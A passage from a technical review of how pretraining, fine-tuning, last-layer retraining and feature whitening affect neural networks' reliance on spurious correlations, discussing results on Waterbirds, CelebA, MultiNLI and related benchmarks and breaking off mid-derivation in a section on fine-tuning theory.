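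## Experiments with one architecture: supervised, self-supervised and no pretraining

Changing only the starting weights, while keeping the architecture and fine-tuning settings fixed, gives a cleaner comparison than a survey of public models. Izmailov and colleagues did this with the ResNet-50. They started from either random weights or weights pretrained on ImageNet-1k with labels, DINO, SimCLR or Barlow Twins, then trained each network on Waterbirds, CelebA, WILDS-FMOW and the chest X-rays.

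Supervised pretraining did best on every dataset, with the self-supervised methods close behind. The randomly initialized network trailed the pretrained ones by a wide margin on Waterbirds and WILDS-FMOW, and by much less on CelebA. In Yang and colleagues' grid, supervised pretraining is also best for the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, but SimCLR is nine points behind.

The failure on WILDS-FMOW is perhaps more informative. ImageNet contains birds but nothing like satellite images, yet pretraining still made a large difference, so the benefit can't come only from classes that ImageNet shares with the target data. Pretraining presumably also provides general detectors for edges, textures and shapes, which are hard to learn from a small dataset.

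The amounts of target data are consistent with this account. CelebA averages about 81,000 training images per class, Waterbirds about 2,400 and WILDS-FMOW about 1,200. The randomly initialized network came close to the pretrained networks only on CelebA.

Izmailov and colleagues trained all five networks with the same settings, which they adapted from earlier work on pretrained networks and did not tune. Networks that start from random weights usually need more training, and often a higher learning rate. But the randomly initialized network got only about 15,000 weight updates on Waterbirds and on WILDS-FMOW, the two datasets where it failed, compared with about 33,000 on CelebA. The experiment may therefore exaggerate the benefit of pretraining, though probably not by enough to reverse the result. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* used a learning rate 20 times higher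 for ResNets trained from scratch than for pretrained ones, and the pretrained ones still had much better ordinary WGA.

### A ResNet-50 with and without ImageNet

Kirichenko and colleagues give exact figures for a narrower comparison of three ResNet-50 models: one pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the target data, one trained from scratch, and one whose ImageNet-pretrained backbone was left unchanged. The table shows their results in per cent, with averages weighted by each group's share of the training data.

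| ImageNet pretraining | Training on target data | Classifier | Waterbirds, WGA | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, WGA | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Original | 74.9 ± 2.4 | 98.1 | 46.9 ± 2.8 | 95.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Refit on training images | 90.2 ± 0.8 | 97.0 | 80.7 ± 2.4 | 85.4 |
| Yes | Yes | Refit on held-out images | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 94.2 | 88.3 ± 1.1 | 89.6 |
| No | Yes | Original | 6.9 ± 3.0 | 88.0 | 39.8 ± 2.0 | 95.7 |
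| No | Yes | Refit on training images | 45.4 ± 4.1 | 69.8 | 83.4 ± 2.6 | 87.5 |
| No | Yes | Refit on held-out images | 53.9 ± 1.8 | 62.6 | 85.0 ± 2.1 | 87.6 |
| Yes | No | Refit on held-out images | 88.7 ± 0.4 | 89.7 | 73.1 ± 2.6 | 80.9 |

(Another table in the paper gives the CelebA averages in the second and third rows as 90.6 and 91.3. The WGA figures agree.)

On CelebA, a network without ImageNet pretraining reached a readout WGA of 85.0%, only 3.3 points below the pretrained network. The standard deviations are large enough that the true gap could be smaller. On Waterbirds, pretraining raised readout WGA by 39 points and ordinary WGA by 68.

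The pattern reverses for the ImageNet backbone without fine-tuning. On Waterbirds, it scored 35 points higher than the network trained from scratch, but on CelebA it scored 12 points lower. ImageNet pretraining apparently gives a network more useful features for birds than for hair colour, which a network can learn directly from CelebA's 162,770 portraits.

The Waterbirds rows also show why the gain from refitting the classifier is a poor measure of core features. Refitting raised the WGA of the scratch-trained network by 47 points, compared with 18 for the pretrained one. But the scratch-trained network still reached only 53.9%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Its original classifier did far worse than chance on its worst group, so even a nearly uninformative readout would be a large improvement.

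### Too few birds, or a preference for the background?

Training from scratch fails on Waterbirds, possibly because the dataset has too few birds for a network to learn what a waterbird looks like. Another possibility is that the dataset has enough birds, but the background is so much easier to learn that the network reduces its training loss without learning much about the birds. If the first explanation is right, a network trained from scratch would fail even without the spurious correlation.

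Kirichenko and colleagues trained a whole ResNet-50 on only the balanced validation images, though not to study the effect of pretraining. Training from scratch gave a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 35.6% on Waterbirds, and starting from ImageNet weights raised it to 89.3%. On CelebA, the same change added less than seven points, for a WGA of 84.4%. The 54-point gap on Waterbirds can't be due to a preference for a predictive background, because the background doesn't predict the class in these images.

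This is good evidence that a few hundred birds are too few, but weaker evidence about the full training set, which is nine times larger. The missing experiment is to train a network from scratch on all 4,795 images with balanced backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues tried balanced backgrounds at that size only with a pretrained network, which reached a WGA of 91.9%.

The scratch-trained network did rely on the background, and one can estimate how heavily. Suppose a network ignores the bird and identifies the background correctly with probability $q$. Backgrounds match the label in 95% of the training distribution, so

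$$\text{average accuracy}=0.95\,q+0.05\,(1-q),\qquad \text{minority accuracy}=1-q$$

An average accuracy of 88.0% implies that $q$ is about 92% and minority accuracy is about 8%, close to the measured WGA of 6.9%. The network therefore behaved almost exactly like one that uses only the background. A perfect background classifier would average 95%, so the network hadn't fully learned the background either. The dataset seems small even for learning the easier of the two features.

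A pretrained network doesn't seem to favor backgrounds over birds. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the usual task, so that the network had to predict the background and the bird was the spurious feature. In the same experiment, a pretrained ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 77.4% on the reversed task and 73.8% on the usual one. Without any minority images in training, the figures were 36.1% and 38.4%. In both tasks, the network used whichever feature matched the label. This network had already learned about birds from ImageNet, though. From random weights, a large expanse of water is probably much easier to learn than the shape of a bird that fills a small part of the picture.

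A network trained from scratch can also learn the core feature despite a strong shortcut. In another of their experiments, a small convolutional network sorted handwritten digits into five classes, each usually with its own colour. When the colour matched the class 99.5% of the time, ordinary WGA was 0% but readout WGA was 80.4%. At 95%, close to the correlation in Waterbirds, they were 40.8% and 91.6%, while a network trained without any correlation reached 94.5%. Digits are easy to tell apart, so some of this readout accuracy might come from features that have little to do with what the network learned about digits.

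The composite images are a harder test because their core feature can be the difference between cars and trucks. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 from scratch on these images. When the digit in the top half matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, the readout could distinguish the vehicles almost as well as a network trained without the digits. When the digit always matched, the readout did about as well as one from a network that had learned only the digits. In these experiments, the shortcut stopped the network from learning a difficult core feature only when it always matched the label.

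On balance, the shortage of birds better explains the low readout on Waterbirds. The preference for the background explains why ordinary WGA fell to 7% rather than to around chance.

### Pretraining for a text task

The amount of training data needed depends on how difficult the core feature is. Training from scratch fails on MultiNLI even though it has over 200,000 training examples, more than CelebA. Izmailov and colleagues trained BERT-Base on MultiNLI from three starting points. The last column of the table shows how well a balanced readout could detect negation words, the spurious feature. All figures are percentages.

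| Pretraining | Average accuracy | Ordinary WGA | Readout WGA | Readout WGA for negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 26.0 | 45.4 | 94.9 |
| English Wikipedia and books | 82.3 | 66.1 | 73.8 | 83.6 |
| Wikipedia in many languages | 80.5 | 62.1 | 72.0 | 83.9 |

Chance is 33% with three classes, so the network trained from scratch did learn something about how the sentences relate. It also encoded the negation words more clearly than either pretrained network. A network can detect "never" by examining single words, but to decide whether one sentence follows from another, it has to compare their meanings, which is apparently hard to learn from the task alone.

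Having some pretraining mattered far more than the choice between these two text collections, since the two pretrained networks differ by less than two points in the readout. The comparison may again understate what a network can achieve from a random start. All three networks trained for five passes at a low learning rate, and the one trained from scratch reached an average accuracy of 59.1%, so it was probably far from fully trained. MultiNLI is also a doubtful test of spurious correlations, so these results are better evidence about learning a hard task than about resisting a shortcut.

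### Scratch-trained networks as models of shortcut reliance

Researchers can study shortcuts with little compute by training networks from scratch on small synthetic datasets such as the coloured digits. The findings may not apply to pretrained networks, which most engineers use.

On CelebA, the pretrained and scratch-trained networks both have a low ordinary WGA and a high readout WGA, so the features of both contain information about hair colour that the original classifier uses poorly. Conclusions drawn from the scratch-trained network alone would be roughly right for the pretrained one.

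On Waterbirds, refitting the last layer corrects most of the pretrained network's errors. The network trained from scratch barely encodes the bird, so no choice of last-layer weights could make it accurate. Someone who tested only the network trained from scratch might conclude that the correlation had destroyed the core feature, when the network had never learned it well.

The effect of model size also depends on pretraining. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* varied the depth and width of networks from several families, using ordinary training until each network fitted the training data. Larger pretrained networks had better WGA than smaller ones on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. They had about the same WGA on two CelebA tasks, the usual one and one with lipstick as the target and earrings as the spurious feature. For networks trained from scratch, size made almost no difference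 on any of the four tasks.

A likely reason is that larger networks learn better features from ImageNet and bring them to the target data. Without pretraining, a larger network has the same 56 waterbirds on land to learn from as a smaller one. If so, the apparent effect of size comes from better pretraining. But the paper measured only ordinary WGA, so it doesn't establish whether the larger pretrained networks encoded the bird better or just gave it more weight.

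The benefit of size may also level off. Ghosal and colleagues found little or no gain from larger BiT models pretrained on ImageNet-1k. Their smallest model was a 50-layer ResNet, whereas the comparison here begins at 18 layers, so much of the improvement might come from the lower end of the range.

### Which regions of an image a network uses

Other researchers have compared training objectives by altering parts of an image and recording how the prediction changes, which measures something different from a readout. These studies use ImageNet, so they need no separate dataset with a planted correlation.

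Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, first identified the core pixels in each image. For each of the 1,000 classes, they found the five most predictive features of a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. Five paid workers then judged whether each feature showed part of the object, which made it core, or a separate object or the background, which made it spurious. The majority vote labeled 4,370 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs core and 630 spurious. An image's core mask covers the regions where the core features respond.

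To test a network, they added random noise either outside the mask or inside it. Core accuracy is the accuracy that remains with noise outside the mask, and spurious accuracy is what remains with noise inside it. Because some networks tolerate any kind of noise better than others, they divided the gap between the two by the largest gap possible at that level of tolerance. They call the result relative core sensitivity (RCS):

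$$\mathrm{RCS}=\frac{\mathrm{acc}_C-\mathrm{acc}_S}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)},\qquad \bar a=\frac{\mathrm{acc}_C+\mathrm{acc}_S}{2}$$

Singla and colleagues' survey of 42 models includes four ResNet-50s that allow a comparison of objectives. For the self-supervised networks, they used a linear classifier on top of frozen features. MoCo-v3 is a self-supervised method that compares altered copies of an image. A higher RCS means that the network depends more on the core region. The figures are in per cent.

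| ResNet-50 pretraining | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 84.5 | 57.6 | 46.4 |
| DINO | 80.8 | 60.8 | 34.3 |
| SimCLR | 75.1 | 53.5 | 30.2 |
| MoCo-v3 | 79.0 | 62.5 | 28.2 |

Supervised pretraining clearly leads, scoring 12 points above DINO. The two have nearly the same average noise tolerance, so the gap reflects where the noise falls rather than how much noise the network tolerates.

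Among vision transformers, by contrast, Singla and colleagues found that self-supervised models had an RCS about 10 points higher on average than supervised ones. The size of the gap depends on which supervised transformer is used for comparison. A small DINO transformer scored 34.4, compared with 31.2 for a plain supervised ViT of the same size and 20.4 for a DeiT, which is trained with much heavier image alterations.

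Those alterations could matter as much as the objective. Singla and colleagues also trained their own supervised ResNet-50 without altering the images, and its RCS was 62.4, which is 16 points higher than the public network's. That gap is as large as the one between supervised pretraining and SimCLR. Another difference is that the public network had already trained on the test images, which come from ImageNet's training set, while Singla and colleagues excluded them from their own network's training.

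They suggest that some alterations damage the core region and so make a network more sensitive to the rest of the image. Izmailov and colleagues have some evidence for this from fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, where erasing random rectangles from the training images lowered readout WGA. They think this happens because a rectangle is more likely to cover the whole bird than the whole background.

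The masks also make the results less certain, because they mark the regions that one supervised ResNet-50 used, and another network might recognise the same object from a part outside the mask. Singla and colleagues enlarged the masks to reduce this problem, but the test could still favour networks that resemble that ResNet-50.

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, avoided both noise and learned masks. They compared three base-size ViTs with the same architecture, one supervised, one trained with DINO and one with MAE. Each cuts an image into 196 patches. A transformer can process an incomplete set of patches, so they removed one patch at a time and recorded how far the network's confidence in the correct class fell:

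$$\Delta_k=p(\text{all patches})-p(\text{all patches except } k)$$

They then compared patches outside the box that human annotators had drawn around the object with patches inside it. One score divides the average $\Delta_k$ outside the box by the average inside, and the other divides the largest value outside by the largest inside. A score above 1 means the network depends more on what is outside the box.

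On the 26,317 images that all three networks classified correctly, the average-based score was 0.33 for DINO, 0.54 for the supervised network and 0.61 for MAE. The maximum-based scores were 0.35, 0.64 and 0.68. "Self-supervised" is therefore too broad a category here, since DINO scored lower than the supervised network on these images and MAE scored higher. DINO also had the lowest scores on the 12,458 images that at least one network got wrong, but the differences were much smaller (the average-based scores were 0.44 for DINO, 0.51 for the supervised network and 0.49 for MAE). Kang and colleagues attribute DINO's result to its training procedure, in which the network learns to match a copy of itself, but they did not vary that procedure to test the idea.

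Boxes are only a rough guide to the core feature. The "space bar" class has some of the highest scores because the box covers a tiny object and the networks use the keyboard around it. More precise outlines of the objects changed most scores by less than 0.05, which suggests that the shape of the box is not a serious problem overall. Removing single patches may be a bigger problem. If half the image is water, removing one patch of it takes away almost no information, so the network's output can barely change even when it relies heavily on the background. The method should work better for small, local cues such as watermarks, which Kang and colleagues found in some high-scoring images.

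### Why sensitivity and recoverability can disagree

A test of image regions depends on the classifier as well as the features. Take a simplified network with one core feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$, whose score is

$$f=w_c\,c+w_s\,s$$

If noise in the background changes $s$ by $\delta$, the score changes by $w_s\delta$. Doubling $w_s$ doubles the network's sensitivity to the background, but it doesn't change a balanced readout, because fitting the readout replaces both weights. Two networks with identical features can therefore differ greatly in sensitivity. A network that encodes neither the bird nor the background would be insensitive to the background, but its readout would be useless.

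A network can be sensitive to a region without having learned a shortcut there. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on birds against plain grey, so the background could not predict the label in the target data. Its worst-group accuracy was 95.5% on grey images but 75.2% on images with ordinary backgrounds, because the unfamiliar scenery disturbed its predictions.

A backbone that has to serve many tasks may need to encode the background. Singla and colleagues found a feature, probably mountains, that is spurious for the ImageNet classes "ski", "marmot" and "Alpine ibex" but core for "valley" and "volcano". A network that discarded this feature would do worse on "valley" and "volcano". The classifier's weights determine whether the network relies on it to predict "marmot".

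These region tests and Yang and colleagues' readouts on Waterbirds do agree on one comparison. In both, supervised pretraining does better than DINO for the ResNet-50 but worse for transformers. The size of the gap differs, though. For the ResNet-50, supervised pretraining is 12 points ahead in RCS and only about one point ahead in the readout.

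## Measurements before and after training on the target data

A readout from a fine-tuned network mixes what the network learned in pretraining with what it learned from the target data. To separate the two, Izmailov and colleagues fitted the balanced readout twice. They first fitted it to a pretrained backbone that had never processed an image from the target data. Then they fine-tuned that backbone with ordinary training and fitted a fresh readout. If $e_0$ is the backbone before fine-tuning, $e_1$ the backbone afterwards and $R$ the readout WGA, the quantity of interest is

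$$\Delta = R(e_1)-R(e_0)$$

A positive $\Delta$ means training on the target data made the core feature easier to decode. The same measurement was also made for the spurious feature.

Both readouts use the same held-out images, so whatever those images contribute on their own is in both scores. But $\Delta$ is a net change, so it could be zero if a network lost some of its pretrained bird features while learning others. This is a real possibility, since a theorem on fine-tuning predicts that it can distort pretrained features. $\Delta$ also doesn't isolate the harm done by the correlation, because the fine-tuned backbone has trained on thousands of extra labelled images, which could improve its features even if the shortcut limited what it learned from them. Measuring that harm would require a comparison with a backbone fine-tuned on similar images without the correlation.

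### Waterbirds

The ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k had a readout WGA of 88.2% before any training on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues compare this with 92.9% after fine-tuning, a gain of 4.7 points, but their three fine-tuning runs averaged 91.1%, which would make the gain about three points. A ConvNeXt-Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k went from 94% to 94.3%, too small a change to be meaningful, given that repeated ResNet-50 runs vary by 0.8 points. For most of the models they tried, fine-tuning improved the readout little or not at all.

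The network could already recognise birds before it was fine-tuned on Waterbirds, and fine-tuning left that ability largely unchanged. The high readouts therefore mostly reflect what it learned in pretraining, rather than learning about birds during fine-tuning despite the misleading background.

This also limits what we can learn about training methods from Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues compared ordinary training, group DRO and two methods that reweight classes or groups on the ResNet-50, with and without early stopping. The readouts all fell between 88.2% and 91.3%. The lowest, from group DRO without early stopping, equals the backbone's score before fine-tuning. Someone who looked only at the readouts after training might credit each method with preserving or building good features, even though they are all within about three points of the starting value.

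Pretraining labels help explain why the starting value is so high. Because ImageNet-22k includes many of the Waterbirds species, a network pretrained on it has already learned to separate them with a linear layer. Let $z$ be the features of an image and $u_k$ the pretrained weights for species $k$. One could build a crude waterbird classifier without any new training by adding up the weights for the water species and subtracting those for the land species:

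$$w=\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{water}}u_k-\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{land}}u_k$$

A readout trained on a few hundred balanced images can find a feature at least as good. Its accuracy then measures how well the pretraining labels covered the task, and is a poor measure of how well the network learns a new feature from biased data. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be the main benchmark for feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining.

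I would keep the benchmark because it can still show whether fine-tuning destroys a feature the network already had, and whether the final classifier uses that feature. But it can't predict which backbone will learn best when pretraining never covered the core feature.

### Hair colour, satellite images and X-rays

On the other three image datasets, fine-tuning improved the readout of every model that Izmailov and colleagues tested. On CelebA, the best frozen backbone, a ConvNeXt-XLarge pretrained on ImageNet-22k, reached 88.3%, and the best fine-tuned one, a ConvNeXt-Large, reached 92.2%. These are different networks, so the 3.9-point gap doesn't measure how much fine-tuning improved either one.

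The gain can be much larger for a weaker backbone. Kirichenko and colleagues raised a ResNet-50 from 73.1% to 88.3% on CelebA, so the frozen ConvNeXt-XLarge scores about the same as the fine-tuned ResNet-50. Better pretraining seems able to replace a good deal of target training even for hair colour, but the two networks also differ in size and design, so the larger image collection may explain only part of the result.

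ImageNet covers little of what the satellite and X-ray tasks need, so gains on these tasks are better evidence that ordinary training can teach a core feature in the presence of a spurious one. Two complications raised earlier matter less for $\Delta$ than for a single readout. The held-out satellite images are closer in date to the test images, but this helps the readouts both before and after fine-tuning. The X-ray readout can use the chest drain because its data are not balanced. But the reported score is the lower of the AUCs for patients with and without a drain, and networks usually do worse on patients without one. An improvement therefore suggests that the network learned other signs of a collapsed lung.

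Izmailov and colleagues fitted readouts throughout ordinary training and found that five or fewer passes through the training data were enough for a nearly optimal score on every dataset. On Waterbirds, five passes are about 750 weight updates. Further training changed the readout's score little, even where it made the original classifier worse on the worst group. Prolonged exposure to the correlation evidently damaged the last layer's weights more than the features underneath. Under group DRO, however, the readout's score on Waterbirds declined somewhat as training went on.

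### Sentence pairs

The gains are largest on MultiNLI, where Izmailov and colleagues tested two sizes each of BERT and DeBERTa, a later language model. The table gives the readout WGA, in per cent, for the core feature (the relation between the sentences) and the spurious feature (the presence of a negation word), along with the gains in percentage points.

| Model | Relation, before | Relation, after | Relation, gain | Negation, before | Negation, after | Negation, gain |
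|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 37.4 | 73.8 | +36.4 | 69.9 | 83.6 | +13.7 |
| BERT-Large | 34.4 | 76.6 | +42.2 | 57.6 | 81.0 | +23.4 |
| DeBERTa-Base | 58.5 | 82.3 | +23.8 | 77.0 | 80.0 | +3.0 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 61.8 | 84.8 | +23.0 | 66.4 | 68.3 | +1.9 |

Before fine-tuning, a linear classifier could extract almost nothing about the relation from either BERT model, as its accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Fine-tuning raised that accuracy by 36 points for BERT-Base and 42 for BERT-Large. The DeBERTa models started much higher and gained 23 or 24 points.

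Pretraining helped considerably, even though the starting scores were low. A BERT-Base trained on MultiNLI from random weights reached a readout of only 45.4%, compared with 73.8% when it was pretrained first. Pretraining apparently gives BERT knowledge of language that fine-tuning can build on but that a linear classifier can't apply to the task directly, so a readout from a frozen pretrained backbone misses this benefit.

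A frozen readout can also rank models wrongly. BERT-Large scores three points below BERT-Base before fine-tuning and nearly three points above it afterward. The gap between the BERT and DeBERTa models is much larger, and their order doesn't change, so a frozen readout may still be useful for comparing models whose scores are far apart. MultiNLI is a doubtful benchmark for spurious correlations, as noted earlier, but that matters little here because the question is what fine-tuning adds.

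### What happens to the spurious feature

The measurements don't fit the idea that a network has a fixed capacity for features, so that learning more about the core feature means encoding less of the spurious one. On CelebA, hair colour (the core feature) became easier to decode while gender (the spurious one) became harder for many of the models. On MultiNLI, both features became easier to decode in all four models. On Waterbirds and the satellite images, Izmailov and colleagues found no consistent trend in the spurious feature.

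How useful each feature is for reducing the training loss may explain part of this. In CelebA, predicting hair color from gender alone is no more accurate than always guessing "not blond", so sharpening the gender feature during fine-tuning would help fairly little. Negation is more informative, since 76% of the MultiNLI training pairs with a negation word are contradictions. The Waterbirds background is more informative still, but pretrained networks may already encode scenery so well that fine-tuning can add little. These explanations have not been tested directly.

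A rise in the negation readout is also weak evidence of a shortcut unless the readout for the relation between the sentences falls. The word "never" can change whether one sentence follows from another, so even a network that understood the sentences perfectly would need to encode it, whereas a network doesn't need to encode the background to identify a bird.

Izmailov and colleagues increased weight decay, a penalty that pulls a network's weights towards zero, while fine-tuning BERT-Base. Raising it from 0 to 3 cut the readout for the relation between sentences from 73.8% to 66.0% and raised the readout for negation from 83.6% to 94.4%. Ordinary worst-group accuracy fell from 66.1% to 43.0%. A strong penalty seems to preserve the feature that depends on single words but weaken the one that requires the harder comparison between sentences. At a weight decay of 10, the network lost much of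 both features.

The evidence that augmentation strengthens a spurious feature is weaker. Erasing random rectangles from the training images gave the highest background readout on Waterbirds, 91.8%, but the readout without any augmentation was 91.4% ± 0.5, so the difference could easily be chance.

### Frozen DINOv2 backbones

Newer self-supervised backbones produce strong readouts without fine-tuning. In *A^2*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) fitted linear classifiers to features from DINOv2 transformers ranging from ViT-S (21 million parameters) to ViT-G (1.1 billion). An ordinary probe is a logistic regression fitted to the biased training images without group labels. The table gives WGA in per cent for Waterbirds, a MetaShift task (cats and dogs photographed in various contexts) and two versions of Spawrious, a benchmark that lets researchers control the spurious correlation.

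| Dataset | Ordinary probe, ViT-S | Ordinary probe, ViT-G | DFR, ViT-S | DFR, ViT-B | DFR, ViT-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.7 | 92.8 | 90.4 | 94.0 | 96.4 |
| MetaShift, cat or dog | 56.0 | 76.8 | 54.5 | 65.9 | 74.2 |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 71.7 | 77.7 | 74.9 | 84.5 | 89.9 |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 25.0 | 52.4 | 49.9 | 69.7 | 73.9 |

On Waterbirds, the ViT-G's 96.4% is above the ConvNeXt-Large's 94.3% after fine-tuning and close to the 97.2% record. DINOv2 uses no labels, so species labels aren't necessary for a good readout, though they may have helped the ConvNeXt. DINOv2's pretraining images may still include many of the same species. If so, the case against Waterbirds as a test of feature learning is even stronger, because avoiding backbones trained with bird labels would not fix the problem.

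In the two ViT-S columns for Waterbirds, the ordinary probe was nearly 18 points worse than DFR, even though the backbone had never trained on Waterbirds. Fitting one linear layer to biased images was enough to make the classifier rely strongly on the background. For the ViT-G, the gap was under four points. Perhaps the bird is easier to separate in the larger model's features, so a classifier has less to gain from using the background.

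On MetaShift, by contrast, DFR did slightly worse than the ordinary probe with both the ViT-S and the ViT-G, probably because the test images show the animals in contexts absent from training. Balancing trains a classifier to ignore a context only if that context appears with both labels in the data used to fit the classifier. If DFR's images contain only the training contexts, balancing them gives no information about the new contexts and may lower accuracy by discarding images. In that case, the 74.2% measures how well the classifier performs in unfamiliar contexts and can't be used to estimate how much the backbone encodes about cats and dogs.

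Another of Rammohan and colleagues' experiments supports this reading. They used the attention of a ViT-S, meaning the weight its final layer gives to each patch, to choose two small crops from each image. They then enlarged the crops, ran them through the same ViT-S and fitted DFR to the combined features. On MetaShift, WGA rose from 54.5% to 67.7%, and on the one-to-one version of Spawrious from 74.9% to 88.8%. On Waterbirds, it barely moved, from 90.4% to 91.0%. The network's weights were identical with and without cropping, so it could recognise more about the animal than a readout from the full image had revealed. The usual readout applies to one summary of the whole picture, in which the surroundings take up some of the space. (Two crops also give the regression twice as many features, which could account for some of the gain.)

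The share of attention a model places on the core object is a poor substitute for a readout. On Waterbirds, the smallest DINOv2 model placed 82.0% of its attention inside the box around the bird and the largest placed only 60.8%, but the largest model's readout was six points better. Rammohan and colleagues found that this share fell with model size in all five self-supervised families they tested, including MAE and the original DINO. Larger models apparently extract more from each patch even though they attend less selectively.

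### The scale of the features

All these comparisons treat a readout as a measure of the information in the features, but it also depends on their scale, because the regression penalises large weights. Suppose the background feature has a standard deviation of 5 and the bird feature has a standard deviation of 1. For a change of one standard deviation to move the classifier's score by one point, the background feature needs a weight of 0.2 and the bird feature needs a weight of 1. Under a squared penalty, the penalties are 0.04 for the background and 1 for the bird, so the penalty for using the bird is 25 times as large.

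*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* gives the general form of this argument. Any set of features has principal directions, which are uncorrelated combinations of features with variances $\lambda_k$. If $v_k$ is the contribution of direction $k$ to the spread of the scores, the penalty on the weights $w$ is

$$\|w\|_2^2=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

A linear classifier needs only small weights to use a direction with a large variance. Whitening removes this advantage by rotating and rescaling the features so that the variance $\lambda_k$ along every direction equals one. Standardising, the usual preparation for DFR, only gives each feature a variance of one. If a hundred features all rise together whenever an image contains water, their shared direction still has a variance of about 100 after standardising.

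The paper works this out for simulated data in which a core feature and a larger spurious feature both predict the label, alongside many noise features. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the spurious attribute and the label, $\sigma^2$ the noise variance in each predictive feature before scaling, and $\zeta=1+\sigma^2$. With more noise features than examples, the contributions of the core and spurious features after whitening approach

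$$\text{core}\to\frac{\zeta-\rho^2}{\zeta^2-\rho^2},\qquad \text{spurious}\to\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{\zeta^2-\rho^2}$$

When the spurious attribute matches the label 90% of the time ($\rho=0.8$) and $\sigma=0.1$, these are about 0.97 and 0.02. Neither depends on the scale of the spurious feature. Without whitening, a large enough scale makes the classifier rely on the spurious feature and use the noise to fit the exceptions.

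On real images, whitening greatly improved an ordinary probe. The probe balanced classes but not groups, and was trained on frozen features from a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds. Whitening raised WGA by 13.5 points over untouched features and by 23.6 points over standardised ones, so standardising lowered WGA by about ten points. For DFR, whitening gave a significant gain on Waterbirds but not on CelebA or MultiNLI.

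Scale matters for DFR even though the background no longer predicts the label in balanced data, probably because the samples are small. The Waterbirds split in this experiment has only 13 held-out waterbirds on land, so each balanced sample has 52 images, a tenth of the usual 532. With 2,048 features and 52 images, many different classifiers fit the sample perfectly, and the penalty determines which one is chosen. It favours high-variance directions, even if other directions make the bird easier to identify. The experiment also used a squared penalty, whereas standard DFR uses L1. The benefit could well be smaller in the readouts that Izmailov and colleagues report.

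Still, two backbones could contain the same information about the bird and get different readouts because the bird accounts for more of the variance in one of them. The paper doesn't rank backbones, but its ordinary probes show that the best way to prepare the features can depend on the network. On CelebA, whitening clearly beat standardising for the ResNet-50, while the two did about equally well for a ViT-B pretrained with DINO. Changing the preparation would therefore change the measured gap between these backbones. It would be safer to fit the readout to raw, standardised and whitened features and rely only on the rankings that hold for all three.

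The same problem affects $\Delta$. Fine-tuning changes the variance of features as well as their content, so a higher readout afterwards may mean that a feature has become more prominent without becoming more informative. This could plausibly explain a three-point gain on Waterbirds, but it is a much less plausible explanation for a 36-point gain on MultiNLI.

Whitening isn't a neutral standard either, because it can inflate directions that contain only noise, particularly when there are about as many features as examples. The paper shrinks its variance estimates to limit this. Whitening also helps only when the spurious feature has the large variance, which may be why it did not improve the probe on MultiNLI.

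### The balance of the held-out data

Earlier work by LaBonte and colleagues found that refitting the last layer on held-out data could improve WGA even when that data had the same group imbalance as the training set. If fresh images alone were enough to improve WGA, some of the gap between ordinary and readout WGA would not come from breaking the correlation.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that neural collapse explained why retraining the last layer on held-out data works. They did not find complete collapse on any of four benchmarks (two image, two text), even in runs more than three times the usual length. Neural collapse is the tendency, late in training, for the features of all training examples in a class to cluster around the class average, which the majority group would dominate. Held-out examples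 don't collapse in this way, so retraining on them might avoid the bias.

They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and for the refit, while keeping the total amounts of data fixed. For a fair comparison, the network without a refit also trained on the held-out portion. The refit gave significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the training data, and it did harm when its data were less balanced. This supports the usual view that DFR helps by removing the correlation. It also fits the chest X-ray results, where Izmailov and colleagues refitted the classifier without balancing the data and often saw no improvement.

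The experiment nearly supplies the comparison that $\Delta$ lacks. At a given ratio, refitting only the last layer gave a WGA very similar to that of a whole network trained at that ratio. The correlation between the two exceeded 0.9 on Waterbirds and on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments where the task is to detect toxicity and the spurious feature is any mention of a demographic group. After its last layer was refitted on balanced data, a backbone trained on strongly biased data thus reached about the same accuracy as a network trained on balanced data throughout. The spurious correlation seems to have done little damage to the features of these pretrained models. CivilComments is stronger evidence for this than Waterbirds, where the backbone could already recognise the birds before training on the target data.

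Poor choices in the original training may do equally little harm to the features. LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2024 that some ways of balancing the classes, such as giving more weight to the smaller class on CelebA, lower WGA badly. Hill and colleagues took a network trained that way and refitted its last layer on class-balanced data. Its WGA came within one standard deviation of the best result from ordinary training with any class-balancing method, so the backbone had kept the information that the original classifier failed to use.

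## Theory of fine-tuning and the experiments that test it

In most of the before-and-after measurements, fine-tuning left the core feature as easy to decode as before, or made it easier. Theory gives a reason to expect the opposite. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proved that fine-tuning a simple network can distort good pretrained features, so that the network makes larger errors on unfamiliar inputs than it would have with a frozen backbone.

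### How fine-tuning can distort features

Their network has two linear layers. A matrix $B$ (the backbone) turns an input $x$ of $d$ numbers into $k$ features, and a vector $v$ (the classifier) takes a weighted sum of them, so the output is $f(x)=v^\top Bx$. Training reduces the squared error. If the output for a training input $x$ is too low by $r$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the backbone by

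$$\Delta B=2\eta\,r\,v\,x^\top$$

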